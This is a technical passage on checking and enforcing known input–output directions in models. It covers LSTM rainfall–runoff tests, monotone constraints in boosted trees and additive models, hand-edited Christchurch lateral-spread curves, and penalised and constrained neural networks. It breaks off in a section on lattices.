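A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's daily flow from the weather over its catchment, the area that drains into it. Conceptual models track water through a few stores, such as snow and soil, using formulas with constants that hydrologists fit to past flows. Many hydrologists now instead use long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which process the weather day by day and retain information about earlier days. The usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which has the same formula as R².

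More rain should increase flow, and warmer air with the same rain should reduce it because more water evaporates. The expected effect of temperature doesn't hold day by day in snowy catchments, where warming first raises the flow by melting snow earlier, then lowers it once the snow has gone.

In *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared two conceptual models, fitted to each catchment separately, with an LSTM trained jointly on 671 catchments in the United States. For the tests, they chose 12 catchments where all three models had an NSE above 0.8 in the fitting period, four each at low, intermediate and very high altitude. They then raised either rainfall by 10% or temperature by 1 °C.

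All the models responded to rainfall in the right direction. When the low, warm catchments got warmer, the conceptual models predicted less flow, apart from brief rises when a flood peak shifted in time. The LSTM often predicted more flow, especially during floods.

The conceptual models could have been wrong too, since they rest on the same expert knowledge as the prior. Reichert and colleagues therefore retrained the LSTM in several ways and repeated the warming test in the low catchments:

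| Training data | Effect of warming on flow |
|---|---|
| All 671 catchments | Mostly wrong direction |
| All 671, with fewer descriptors of each catchment | Wrong direction |
| 515 catchments below 1,000 m | Mostly wrong direction |
| 361 catchments below 500 m | Wrong direction |
| 211 catchments below 300 m | Mostly right direction |

All of these versions fitted the past flows very well. The real effect of warming on a lowland river can't depend on whether the training set includes mountain catchments, so the fault is probably in the networks rather than the prior. One likely reason is that warm days bring meltwater in the mountains, and the network partly applied that pattern to the lowlands. Adding data made the response to warming worse here, but the fit got worse when Reichert and colleagues cut the training set further.

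Four of the five versions failed, but this doesn't show how often LSTMs fail, because Reichert and colleagues trained the extra versions to investigate a failure they had already found. They also say they chose catchments to expose problems, not to give a representative overview. In the high catchments, the LSTM's responses had the right directions but were smaller and smoother than those of the conceptual models, and a direction test can't determine which size is correct.

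### When the direction is right but the size is wrong

Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, also tested the size of the response. They raised the temperature inputs for 212 catchments around the Great Lakes by 4 °C and left rainfall unchanged. Another input was potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the supply were unlimited. One common formula calculates it from temperature alone and exaggerates the effect of warming, while another also accounts for the energy available from radiation. A sound model should predict a smaller loss of water with the second formula.

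Three conceptual models predicted a median loss of flow of 17% to 25% with the temperature formula but 6% to 9% with the energy formula. An LSTM predicted a loss of 20% with the energy formula and about as much with the temperature formula. Wi and Steinschneider conclude that the LSTM had learned the historical correlation between temperature and evaporation rather than the effect of evaporation itself. An ordinary direction test would not have caught this, because the typical response had the right sign.

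Those runs changed only the daily inputs. The networks also received fixed descriptors of each catchment, such as its average temperature and the share of its precipitation that falls as snow. When Wi and Steinschneider updated these to match the warmer climate, the LSTM and two related networks predicted more flow at 15% to 40% of locations, depending on the network and the formula. The update made the inputs more consistent with one another but made the predictions worse. Wi and Steinschneider suggest that the training data covered too narrow a range of climates. An LSTM trained on 531 catchments across the United States gave stable results with or without the update, but it still predicted far too large a loss of water (25%).

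In an earlier experiment, Wi and Steinschneider simulated warming of up to 4 °C in 15 Californian catchments. Their regional LSTM predicted that warming would increase total flow in 6 of them. The national LSTM predicted an increase in 27 of its 531 catchments, or 5%. Not all 27 cases are clear errors, because 17 of these catchments have some permanent snow or ice, and melting could temporarily add water in some of those.

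### Later tests of the same kind of network

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026) report a much higher figure in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*. They studied 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well, and extracted the model's response to a short pulse in a single input. In over 70% of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a short rise in temperature increased the simulated flow, even without rainfall.

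The 5% and the 70% can both be right, because Wi and Steinschneider counted catchments where total flow rose over many years, whereas Bayati and colleagues looked at the response to a brief warm spell. A network can predict extra flow for a few days after a warm spell and still predict less flow over the year. Bayati and colleagues list several possible causes, including seasonal confounding and training on different kinds of catchment together. Reichert and colleagues' results support the second.

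Ley, Bormann and Casper (2025) studied a German river and concluded that LSTMs need physical restrictions to behave plausibly in climates outside their training data. They also questioned a standard evaporation formula that had worked well there in the recent climate, so extrapolation problems aren't limited to neural networks.

### A benchmark with 37 physics tests

*HydroTuring* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 32 hydrological models through 37 tests of the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. About half of the tests compare two or more runs of the same case, usually with one input changed. Seven AI-based models failed 26% of the tests that could be run on them, and 22 conventional models failed 24%. These rates are only roughly comparable because the set of tests differed between models, but conventional models clearly fail such tests too.

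Most of these failures are not reversals. One of the AI-based models, a pretrained LSTM from the same line as an operational flood-forecasting system, outputs only flow, so only 11 of the tests applied to it. It failed six, but the response had the wrong sign in only one of them, where adding 120 mm of rain lowered the flow on a later day by 0.18 mm. When the air was made 3 °C warmer or cooler, the predicted flow always changed in the right direction, but the change was too small to pass in three of five runs. When the biggest storm was enlarged up to tenfold, only 7% of the added rain appeared in the predicted flow, although the soil could not have held the rest.

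When the benchmark withdrew 380 mm of water for irrigation over ten years, 20 of 27 models showed no change in any part of their water budget.

Two of the tests are close to direction priors. The first requires that extra rain not lower the flow on any later day, and 8 of 28 models failed it. The second requires that a storm produce more runoff on wet ground than on dry ground, and 10 of 28 failed it. The second test also sets a minimum difference, so a model can fail it without reversing the effect. Four of the ten models that failed were saved versions of one network from different stages of training. Three of these four had the right direction but too small a difference, and one reversed the effect.

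Violation rates also depend on the rule for passing a test. Li and colleagues require a model to pass each test on all of several randomly generated weather records. To check this rule, they built a faulty model that never predicts more than 25 mm of runoff a day. It failed the extreme-storm test on 6 of 10 records. Of the 120 ways to choose three of those records, 116 include at least one that the model failed. The model would therefore fail 97% of tests that use three records, compared with 60% of tests that use one.

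The catchment and weather in most of these tests are invented, so a network trained on real rivers may fail because the case is unlike anything in its training data. Results also depend on how the tester connects the model to the benchmark. For another AI-based model, one reasonable choice for a missing catchment descriptor changed two verdicts.

### The rates side by side

The table lists the main rates for models without direction constraints, except that some of the 90 models Sharma and Wehrheim tested have them.

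| Study | Models | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbas and colleagues | XGBoost, bladder cancer | Single tests in which predicted risk fell, with no tolerance | 47.5% |
| Abbas and colleagues | Logistic regression, same patients | The same | 41.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Three models, heart disease | Single tests on one input, probably with swapped labels | 77–87% |
| Ben Braiek and colleagues | Neural network, angle of attack | Valid random inputs that broke a rule | About 1.1% |
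| Ben Braiek and colleagues | Neural network, wing temperature | The same, but many broke a noise rule | About 0.008% |
| Poudel and Kandel | Two ordinary models, strengthened beams in fire | Violations of their own physics checks | 67.7% and 55.3% |
| Kumar | 12 XGBoost variants, ground failure | Site profiles with at least one fall | 100% |
| Kumar | 4 additive variants, ground failure | The same | 96.7% |
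| Sharma and Wehrheim | 90 models, ten data sets | Models in which a solver-based search found a reversal | 76% |
| Spieker and colleagues | Equally good models, houses and wine | Comparisons in which two models moved in opposite directions | 1–2% and 14% |
| Zacher and Lienkamp | Two network designs, bus planning | Cases that failed the isolated-stop test | Over 99% |
| Reichert and colleagues | Five LSTM versions, low catchments | Versions with the wrong response to rainfall | 0 of 5 |
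| Reichert and colleagues | The same | Versions with the wrong response to warming | 4 of 5 |
| Wi and Steinschneider, earlier experiment | Regional and national LSTMs | Catchments where total flow rose with warming | 40% and 5% |
| Wi and Steinschneider | Three networks, Great Lakes | Locations where flow rose with warming, with descriptors updated | 15–40% |
| Bayati and colleagues | LSTM, rain-dominated catchments | Catchments where flow rose after a short warm spell | Over 70% |
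| Li and colleagues, HydroTuring | 7 AI-based models | Physics tests failed, most of them not reversals | 26% |
| Li and colleagues, HydroTuring | 22 conventional models | The same | 24% |

The table's figures are comparable only within a study, and only where the researchers used the same cases, steps and tolerance. XGBoost and logistic regression are comparable on the bladder cancer data, as are Kumar's two model families. The 47.5% for bladder cancer and the 1.1% for aircraft aren't comparable, because one study counted every fall in risk and the other ignored small deviations. The table also doesn't show that LSTMs are worse than the aircraft networks, because the unit is a catchment in one study and a random input in the other.

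The 76% from Sharma and Wehrheim shows that reversals are common enough for an engineer to check an unconstrained model before relying on its directions. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of engineering models contain reversals, because the ten data sets are not a sample of engineering problems and a different search would have produced a different number.

The engineering rows cover beams in fire, ground failure, aircraft, bus planning and rivers, but not batteries, building energy or process plants. The table also has no rate for pretrained tabular models, which are networks trained on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new table without further fitting.

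### Whether accuracy predicts consistency

In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui (2021) trained various models to predict the size of floods in Germany, then checked whether the predictions followed known relations, such as more rain producing more runoff. They were surprised to find no correlation between a model's accuracy and how consistently its predictions followed these relations. Reichert and colleagues cite this result but caution that the relationship may not always be so weak.

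Other studies support the weaker claim that a high score doesn't guarantee physically realistic behavior. In Wi and Steinschneider's test catchments, the LSTM had a median NSE of 0.68 in the test period, compared with 0.47 to 0.50 for conceptual models borrowed from nearby catchments, yet its response to warming was less realistic than theirs. Li and colleagues fitted two simple models to the same flow record. The model that conserved water had an NSE of 0.97, but the one that lost 15% of its water to a hidden leak still reached 0.93, above the 0.75 threshold for "very good" in a widely used guideline. We can't tell from Kumar's unconstrained XGBoost variants whether accuracy helps, because all of them failed on every profile.

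Kirchner (2026), in *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints*, notes that tests of fit emphasise some aspects of a model's behaviour and obscure others, for conventional models as well as for networks. A short calculation shows how little the fit guarantees about direction. Suppose a model's prediction is never wrong by more than $e$, and the true output rises by $\Delta$ when an input moves from $a$ to $b$. In the worst case, the prediction is too high by $e$ at $a$ and too low by $e$ at $b$, so

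$$\hat f(b) - \hat f(a) \ge \Delta - 2e.$$

A model's accuracy guarantees that it predicts the right direction of change only if the true change is more than twice the model's largest error. For a concrete model that is never wrong by more than 3 MPa, that means a change in strength of more than 6 MPa. Such a model could reverse the 3.7 MPa fall in Abrams's formula between water-to-cement ratios of 0.45 and 0.50, but not the 7.1 MPa fall between 0.45 and 0.55. In practice, engineers know only the average error on the test cases, which can be much smaller than the largest error.

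The bound describes the worst case, and most models do better because their errors at neighbouring points are similar and largely cancel. How well they cancel depends on the shape of the learned function, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Extremely accurate models should therefore have fewer reversals, but among models with similarly good scores, accuracy may be a poor guide to which ones have fewer reversals.

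More training doesn't necessarily help either. In the HydroTuring tests, one network failed two tests after 27 passes through its training data and six after 2,707 passes. Li and colleagues suggest running the tests on saved versions of a network and choosing among them by physical consistency as well as fit. An engineer who does this needs new tests to estimate the chosen version's violation rate, because that version was selected for doing well on the first set.

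## How are tree-based and additive models made to respect a direction?

An engineer can build a known direction into a model during training or impose it on the model afterward. In both cases, the basic problem is to find the rising sequence of numbers closest to one that sometimes falls.

### Isotonic regression

Statisticians call this isotonic regression. Take values $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, listed in order of the input, with weights $w_i$ such as the number of cases behind each value. The task is to find $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ that minimise

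$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (y_i - g_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_1 \le g_2 \le \cdots \le g_n.$$

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this exactly:

1. Go through the values from left to right, treating each as a block of its own.
2. If a block is lower than the one before it, merge the two and give the merged block their weighted average.
3. Compare the merged block with the block before it, and merge again if necessary.
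4. Move on to the next value.

For the numbers 3, 6, 4 and 2, with equal weights, the steps are:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 and 6 are in order | 3, 6, 4, 2 |
| 4 is below 6, so the two become 5 | 3, 5, 5, 2 |
| 2 is below 5, so the last three become 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| 3 is below 4, so the algorithm stops | 3, 4, 4, 4 |

The squared error is 8. Replacing each value with the highest so far would also give a sequence that never falls (3, 6, 6, 6), but with a squared error of 20. If the final 2 came from one case and the other values from ten cases each, the last three values would become 4.86 instead of 4, because a value based on few cases has little influence.

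A sequence that falls throughout, such as 4, 3, 2, 1, becomes flat at its average, 2.5. This is why the constrained bladder cancer model hardly used tumour stage. The same algorithm fits a decreasing relationship if the order is reversed.

### Constraints inside boosted trees

Isotonic regression handles one input at a time, whereas a tree splits on several. Boosting software therefore applies the constraint while it grows each tree. XGBoost's *split_evaluator.h*, a source file from the library's version for graphics processors and similar hardware, contains the whole rule. For an input that should raise the output, it works as follows:

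1. For each candidate split, compute the best value for each of the two new leaves. If a value lies outside the limits inherited from higher up the tree, move it to the nearest limit.
2. If the split is on the constrained input and the left value is higher than the right one, reject the split.
3. After accepting a split on the constrained input, take the midpoint of the two values. Nothing below the left branch may exceed it, and nothing below the right branch may fall short of it.
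4. After a split on any other input, pass the existing limits on to both branches.

Suppose a tree predicts a ground-failure score that should rise with shaking. The training algorithm accepts a split that gives 1 for weak shaking and 3 for strong shaking, and sets the limit at 2. It rejects a split that gives 2.0 for weak shaking and 1.4 for strong shaking, because the score would fall as shaking increased.

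Checking the order alone would not be enough. Say that both branches of the accepted split divide again by elevation, which has no constraint, and that the data favour these values:

| | Weak shaking | Strong shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Low ground | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| High ground | 0.2 | 3.2 |

Without the limit, the score on low ground would fall from 2.6 to 2.4 as shaking increases, even though every split on shaking is in the right order. The limit prevents this by lowering the 2.6 to 2.

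The limit also affects which splits the tree chooses. With squared error and no regularisation, giving a leaf the value $w$ reduces the total squared error by $n(2mw - w^2)$, where $n$ is the number of cases in the leaf and $m$ is their average remaining error. For the low-ground leaf, the reduction per case falls from 6.76 at a value of 2.6 to 6.40 at the limit of 2. A split therefore reduces the error less when the limit changes its leaf values, and the tree may choose a different split.

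Such a tree is monotone, which can be shown by comparing two sites that differ only in shaking. If no split on shaking separates them, they reach the same leaf and get the same prediction. Otherwise, at the first split that separates them, the site with weaker shaking goes left, where no value exceeds the midpoint, and the other goes right, where no value is below it. Later splits can only tighten these limits. The boosted model is the sum of such trees, so its score can't fall as shaking increases, and converting the score to a probability preserves the order.

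A monotonic constraint removes both real and false reversals. In an example from XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* page, the simulated output rises overall but oscillates, and the constrained model flattens the oscillation even though it is part of the true relationship.

### How the libraries differ

LightGBM uses the same midpoint rule by default. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) show in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* that this rule is stricter than necessary. In their example, the output must rise from left to right. The first split gives 0.3 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the right side then splits into an upper part at 0.5 and a lower part at 0.8. A group of points in the lower left has a true value of 0.7. Predicting 0.7 there would still keep the output rising, because the points directly to the right have a value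 of 0.8.

| Method | Limit for these points | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | Halfway between 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Faster alternative | Lowest value anywhere on the right | 0.5 |
| Slower alternative | Lowest value directly to their right | 0.7 |

Both alternatives have to recheck leaves in other branches after a split, since a new leaf can change the limits on them. The slower one can take up to twice as long in extreme cases. LightGBM now offers them as the "intermediate" and "advanced" settings and describes the default, "basic", as over-constraining the predictions.

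Auguste and colleagues also propose penalizing splits on constrained inputs near the top of a tree, where the limits affect the most leaves. With the penalty set to 2, the tree can't split on a constrained input at its first two levels, and such a split counts for half its usual gain at the third level and three-quarters at the fourth. On census data for 48,842 people, their best method, which combines the slower alternative with the penalty, reduced loss by up to 1% early in training but by about 0.1% at the model's best point. The looser rules therefore made little difference to a model with many small trees, because later trees can correct what earlier ones couldn't express. Auguste and colleagues expect larger gains with larger trees.

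XGBoost's faster tree-building methods consider only a limited number of split points, and the monotonic constraint may rule out all of them, which leaves the trees too shallow. The documentation suggests dividing the inputs into more bins. Version 3.4.0 added a rule for models with several outputs. If a split puts one output's two leaf values in the wrong order, the rule gives both leaves a common value for that output instead of rejecting the split. Without regularisation, the common value is the weighted average of the two, as in the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, so 2.0 and 1.4 would both become 1.7 if the leaves were the same size.

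CatBoost accepts constraints only on numerical inputs and only when training on a CPU, and its documentation doesn't explain how it enforces them. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) says that CatBoost uses symmetric trees, which apply the same split at every node of a level, and preserves the direction through a shrinkage mechanism that adjusts leaf values at each round. If shrinkage only multiplies the model by a positive number, it can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed effect would stay reversed.

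LightGBM's linear tree option removes the guarantee. Each leaf contains a small linear model instead of a constant, and LightGBM enforces the constraint when it chooses the splits but not when it fits these linear models. A prediction constrained to increase with a feature can therefore decrease within a leaf, even though every split is in the right order.

### Additive models and their curves

An additive model keeps the effect of each input separate:

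$$f(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_{j} u_j(x_j) + \sum_{\text{pairs}} v_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $u_j$ is a curve that an engineer can plot, and each $v_{jk}$ is a map for a pair of inputs. An explainable boosting machine learns the curves by boosting. It fits a very small tree using one input, adds a small fraction of it to the model, and does the same for the next input, often cycling through the inputs thousands of times. The trees for each input add up to its curve. The machine then selects the pairs that best explain the remaining error and learns their maps the same way.

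If the model has no pair terms, it is increasing in an input exactly when that input's curve never falls. With pair terms, the requirement applies to the total. Let $\Delta u_j$ be the change in the curve when input $j$ moves up by one bin, and $\Delta v_{jk}(x_k)$ the change in a map at a given value of the other input. The model never falls in input $j$ if, at every step between bins,

$$\Delta u_j + \sum_k \min_{x_k} \Delta v_{jk}(x_k) \ge 0.$$

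Each map's minimum depends on a different second input, so if the inputs can take any combination of values, all the worst cases can occur at once and the condition is exact. An engineer can check it by simple arithmetic, without the logic solver that larger tree models need.

*Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost* (Hu, Aramideh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why a monotone model's individual terms don't have to be monotone. In the function $x_3 + x_4 + x_3x_4$, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the product falls as $x_3$ rises whenever $x_4$ is negative. But the slope of the whole function in $x_3$ is $1 + x_4$, which is never negative. A map of the interaction alone can't be monotone. With independent inputs, the interaction averages zero over $x_4$ at every value of $x_3$, so if it rises with $x_3$ at one value of $x_4$, it must fall at another. When inputs are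 correlated, even the single-input curves may fall in a model that is monotone as a whole.

This makes it hard to constrain an explainable boosting machine, which learns its curves and maps in separate stages. Hu and colleagues start from XGBoost instead:

1. Choose the most important pairs of inputs.
2. Train XGBoost with monotone constraints, allowing only those pairs to appear together in a branch.
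3. Assign each leaf to the input or pair that its splits use, and add the leaves up into curves and maps.
4. Move any part of a map that a single-input curve can express into that curve.

The last two steps only rearrange the terms, so the predictions and the guarantee stay the same. In simulations with 15,000 cases, the constrained model and an ordinary explainable boosting machine had almost identical test errors (2.013 and 2.015 on the function with interactions, where noise alone gives an error of 2). The ordinary machine's fit still fell in places, although the true function never does. The test was a single run on monotone data, the most favourable case for a constraint.

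### Editing the Christchurch model by hand

An engineer can see the curves of an additive model and so can also replace the ones that look wrong. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) did this in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, using a model of the same 7,291 Christchurch sites that Kumar used for formal checks. Their model used the four inputs from Kumar's study plus elevation, so it contained five curves and ten maps.

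They judged several parts of it non-physical:

- The groundwater curve lowered the risk where groundwater was shallower than 0.7 m, although shallow groundwater leaves more soil able to liquefy.
- The map for groundwater and shaking also lowered the risk where groundwater was shallower than 1.2 m and shaking exceeded 0.51 g.
- The shaking curve peaked near 0.46 g and was strongly negative above 0.51 g.

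Sparse data explain the first two. Only 21 training sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 m, and the ground spread at 2 of them. The ground also spread at only 2 of the 35 sites with both shallow groundwater and strong shaking. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that soil type, which the model does not include, prevented spreading at the other sites.

To replace the groundwater and shaking curves, they sampled 100 points along each one, discarded those that conflicted with physics, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the rest. An S-shape fitted poorly for distance to the river, because the risk drops sharply a short way from the bank, so they drew a step by hand.

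For the three maps that pair these inputs, they added the two new curves and rescaled the sum to the original map's range. They then replaced only the cells where the original differed from this sum by more than 40% of its range, about 12% of the cells for groundwater and shaking. A different threshold, based on the percentage change in each cell, mostly altered cells near zero and did not fix the problem.

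| Test score | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| False alarms, share of all sites | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Missed cases, share of all sites | 13.2% | 12.8% |

The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. At one of those 109 sites, 90 m from the river with shaking of 0.52 g, the ground didn't spread. The original model predicted this correctly because its map for distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the log-odds of spreading. The edited map contributes +3.2. Hsiao and colleagues prefer the edited model's answer because the relationship behind it agrees with physics, and they attribute the error to unrecorded soil conditions.

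That preference makes sense for a model that will be used in other places, but the study doesn't establish that the edited model is monotone in shaking. The map for elevation and shaking was the most influential term in the original model, and Hsiao and colleagues left it unchanged because elevation has no clear physical direction. But shaking does have one, and the map can still reverse it at some elevations. The 40% threshold could also have let large errors through. The original map for distance and shaking includes scores of −3.7 and +3.2, so its range is at least 6.9, and cells that are wrong by up to about 2.8 could have been kept. An error of that size can move a probability from 50% to 94%. Their evidence of consistency is a SHAP plot in which the contribution of shaking rises steadily, but such a plot can hide local reversals.

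The method may also count some effects twice, because a replaced cell contains the sum of two curves that the model already includes separately. This double counting may have contributed to the extra false alarms.

### Editing or refitting

InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the documentation for a widely used version of the explainable boosting machine, recommends correcting a curve after training. The "monotonize" function applies isotonic regression to the curve for one input. It doesn't change the pair terms, so the documentation advises leaving out every pair term that includes that input if the whole model has to be monotone in it.

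Isotonic regression edits a curve more cautiously than fitting an S-shape does. Suppose a model's curve for shaking has scores of −0.5, 0.8 and −1.5 for weak, medium and strong shaking, with equal weights. Isotonic regression turns these into −0.5, −0.35 and −0.35, which is almost flat. An S-curve fitted to the first two scores would keep the rise and continue it into strong shaking, where the score learned from the data falls. An engineer who uses the S-curve therefore relies on physics for the size of the effect as well as its direction.

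The case against constraints during training comes from a public discussion. Garve, in *Monotone models*, asked InterpretML's developers to add them, arguing that later edits change what the model has learned. The developers replied that training can get around a constraint by using a correlated input. Suppose two columns record the same quantity, and the output in the data falls by 1 per unit although it should rise. The table gives the slopes that a linear model would have if it shared the effect equally between the columns when nothing constrains it:

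| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Column 1 constrained in training | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Column 1 edited afterwards | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both constrained in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Constraining one column removes the reversed effect from its curve but leaves the predictions for real cases unchanged. Editing removes only half of the reversed effect, while constraining both columns removes all of it. A direction test that moves the columns together would detect the reversed effect that remains in the other three models.

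The developers make an exception for physical systems in which the relationship is certainly monotone. Most direction priors in engineering meet this condition, but the correlations in the data remain. In Christchurch, constraining the effect of shaking could shift part of the reversed pattern to elevation.

Refitting has the advantage of letting the other terms adjust, whereas a manual edit leaves them at the values that suited the old curve. Even so, the edited Christchurch model scored higher (75.0%) than Kumar's additive models with constrained shaking (70.5%) or four constrained inputs (67.2%). The comparison isn't fair, because the edited model also used elevation and still had terms that can reverse the effect of shaking.

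Refitting with constraints is the better choice when the direction rests on physics and the training data are available, because it guarantees the direction for the whole model. An unconstrained additive model is still worth fitting first, because its curves show where the data disagree with the expected direction. Hand-editing is more useful when nobody can retrain the model, or when the engineer knows more than the sign of an effect, such as how abruptly risk falls with distance from a riverbank.

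## How are neural networks and other smooth models made to respect a direction?

To make a neural network respect a known direction, an engineer can penalise wrong slopes during training, which makes reversals less likely, or restrict the model so that reversals are impossible. Boosting software can reject a split that goes the wrong way, but a neural network has no splits. Training changes all its weights together in small steps, and each weight affects the predictions for many cases.

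### Soft penalties

A soft penalty adds a second term to the training loss. In the version that Liu and colleagues use before certifying a network, the loss is

$$\text{training error} + \lambda \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\left(0,\; -s\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\mathbf{x}_m)\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is the expected sign, $+1$ or $-1$, as in a direction test. The sum runs over $M$ chosen points, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong slope costs.

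Suppose predicted strength should fall as the water-to-cement ratio rises, and a network's slopes at four points are −7, −5, −3 and +2 MPa per 0.1 of ratio. Only the last has the wrong sign, so the penalty is $2^2/4 = 1$. The table compares this network with two others that differ from it only at the fourth point. The errors in the table are invented.

| Slope at the fourth point | Mean squared error | Penalty | Loss, λ = 0.5 | Loss, λ = 5 |
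|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 14.00 |
| +1 | 9.2 | 0.25 | 9.33 | 10.45 |
| 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

With the smaller weight, the best of the three slopes is still in the wrong direction. With the larger weight, a slope of zero has the lowest loss, but only because the table includes no slopes between 0 and +1. If the error varies smoothly between these values, the lowest loss is at a slope of about +0.13, which is still in the wrong direction. Because the penalty is squared, it is negligible for a tiny slope in the wrong direction, so even a weak pattern in the data can outweigh it.

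Liu and colleagues found that this penalty always left the lowest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant $b$ to correct it. For an output that should rise, $\max(0, b - \text{slope})^2$ would penalize any slope below $b$ and so push the slope to be slightly positive. But their printed formula, $\max(b, -\text{slope})^2$, would not discourage negative slopes smaller in size than $b$.

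Reversals can also remain between the points. Take a network that has learned

$$S = 70 - 70x - \sin(40\pi x),$$

a falling line with a ripple of 1 MPa. At ratios of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, the slope is −196 MPa per unit of ratio, so a penalty computed at those ratios is zero. Halfway between them, the slope is +56, and the prediction rises by about 0.6 MPa each time. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing 1,024 new random points at every training step. But in a model with ten inputs, 1,024 points are only as many as a grid with two values per input. Penalties computed at the training cases leave larger gaps, because, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out, they enforce the direction only where there are data.

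Plots of one input at a time may miss violations that remain after training with a penalty. Liu and colleagues trained a penalised network on criminal records to predict reoffending. For one person, the curves for all four constrained inputs had the right direction, but moving several of those inputs together still changed the prediction the wrong way.

### Penalising departures from a trend line

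Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, argue that slope penalties lack a reference for what correct behaviour looks like. In each batch of training cases, they fit a straight line with slope $a$ to the network's own predictions against one input. They then sort the cases by prediction and compare neighbours in the list:

$$v_i = \max(0,\; a\,\Delta x_i - \Delta \hat f_i)$$

Here $\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta \hat f_i$ are the differences in input and prediction between two neighbours. The penalty is the sum of the squares of $v_i$.

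This formula can miss a complete reversal. If the predictions are 3, 2 and 1 at inputs of 1, 2 and 3, the fitted slope $a$ is −1. Sorting by prediction puts the inputs in the order 3, 2, 1, so both $a\,\Delta x_i$ and $\Delta \hat f_i$ are 1 at each step and the penalty is zero. Neighbours in the sorted list also have different values of the other inputs, so the penalty doesn't isolate the effect of one input.

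Salim and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated cases and on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago. In Chicago, they expected five inputs, such as the density of jobs at the destination, never to lower the number of trips. They trained four network designs with a penalty on one input at a time, trying five penalty weights. For each combination of design and input, they report the weight with the lowest error. With that weight, the mean squared error fell in 19 of the 20 Chicago combinations, by 1% to 36%, and rose by 2% in the other. On the simulated data, it fell by 3% to 20%.

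Choosing the best of five runs overstates the penalty's benefit. In the full Chicago results, only 56 of the 100 penalised runs had a lower error than the unpenalised network of the same design. For the two designs with the lowest unpenalised errors, only 14 of 50 did. Each design had a single unpenalised run, so some of the gains may arise because that run happened to have a high error. Salim and colleagues don't report how often any of the networks reversed an effect, so the study provides no evidence that the penalty reduces reversals.

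### Networks that can't reverse an effect

In each layer of a network, unit $i$ computes the following, where the nonlinear function $\sigma$ is called the activation:

$$h_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{ik} x_k + b_i\Big)$$

If no weight is negative and $\sigma$ never decreases, raising an input can't lower any $h_i$. The next layer takes these values as its inputs, so the same argument applies to each layer up to the output. The software keeps a weight from going negative by training an unrestricted number and using its absolute value or square as the weight.

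Most engineering models have some inputs that should raise the output, some that should lower it, and some with no known direction. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method for handling all three. The first layer uses the absolute value of a weight for an input that should raise the output, the negative of that absolute value for one that should lower it, and the weight itself where the direction is unknown. Later layers need non-negative weights.

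Batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales values between layers, can break the guarantee because it normally includes a trainable factor that could turn negative. *Learning to Bound* (2026) leaves this factor out of a network that estimates bounds in probability models. That network had no violations, while the output of an unconstrained one moved the wrong way on 28.6% of the pairs tested.

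The activation function also limits which curves the network can fit. The usual choice, ReLU, is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. The slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives a convex function, and applying ReLU keeps it convex, so the network can only curve upwards. Concrete gains strength quickly at first and slowly later, for example 0, 32 and 40 MPa at 0, 14 and 28 days. A convex curve can't level off like this, and its closest fit to these three values is a straight line through 4, 24 and 44 MPa.

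Activations that flatten at both ends, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, remove this limit. But Sartor and colleagues note that these activations make training harder, because the training signal almost vanishes on the flat parts. They also bound the output, so the network can't continue a trend far beyond the data.

### Min-max networks, lattices and mixed activations

A min-max network sorts increasing linear functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group and then the maximum over the groups. Neither operation can reverse a direction. Taking the minimum lets a curve level off. A single group of two lines, with $t$ the age in days, reproduces the concrete example exactly:

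$$S = \min(2.29\,t,\;\; 24 + 0.57\,t)$$

Training is difficult because only one line determines the prediction for any given case, so that case does not update the others. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a smooth version from 2024 fixes this. The paper also describes networks that model the slope instead. One network produces a slope that is always positive, and integrating it gives an increasing function.

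A lattice is a table of values at the corners of a grid, with interpolation in between. With two inputs that range from 0 to 1, it might hold these values:

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | 10 | 15 |
| First input 1 | 20 | 30 |

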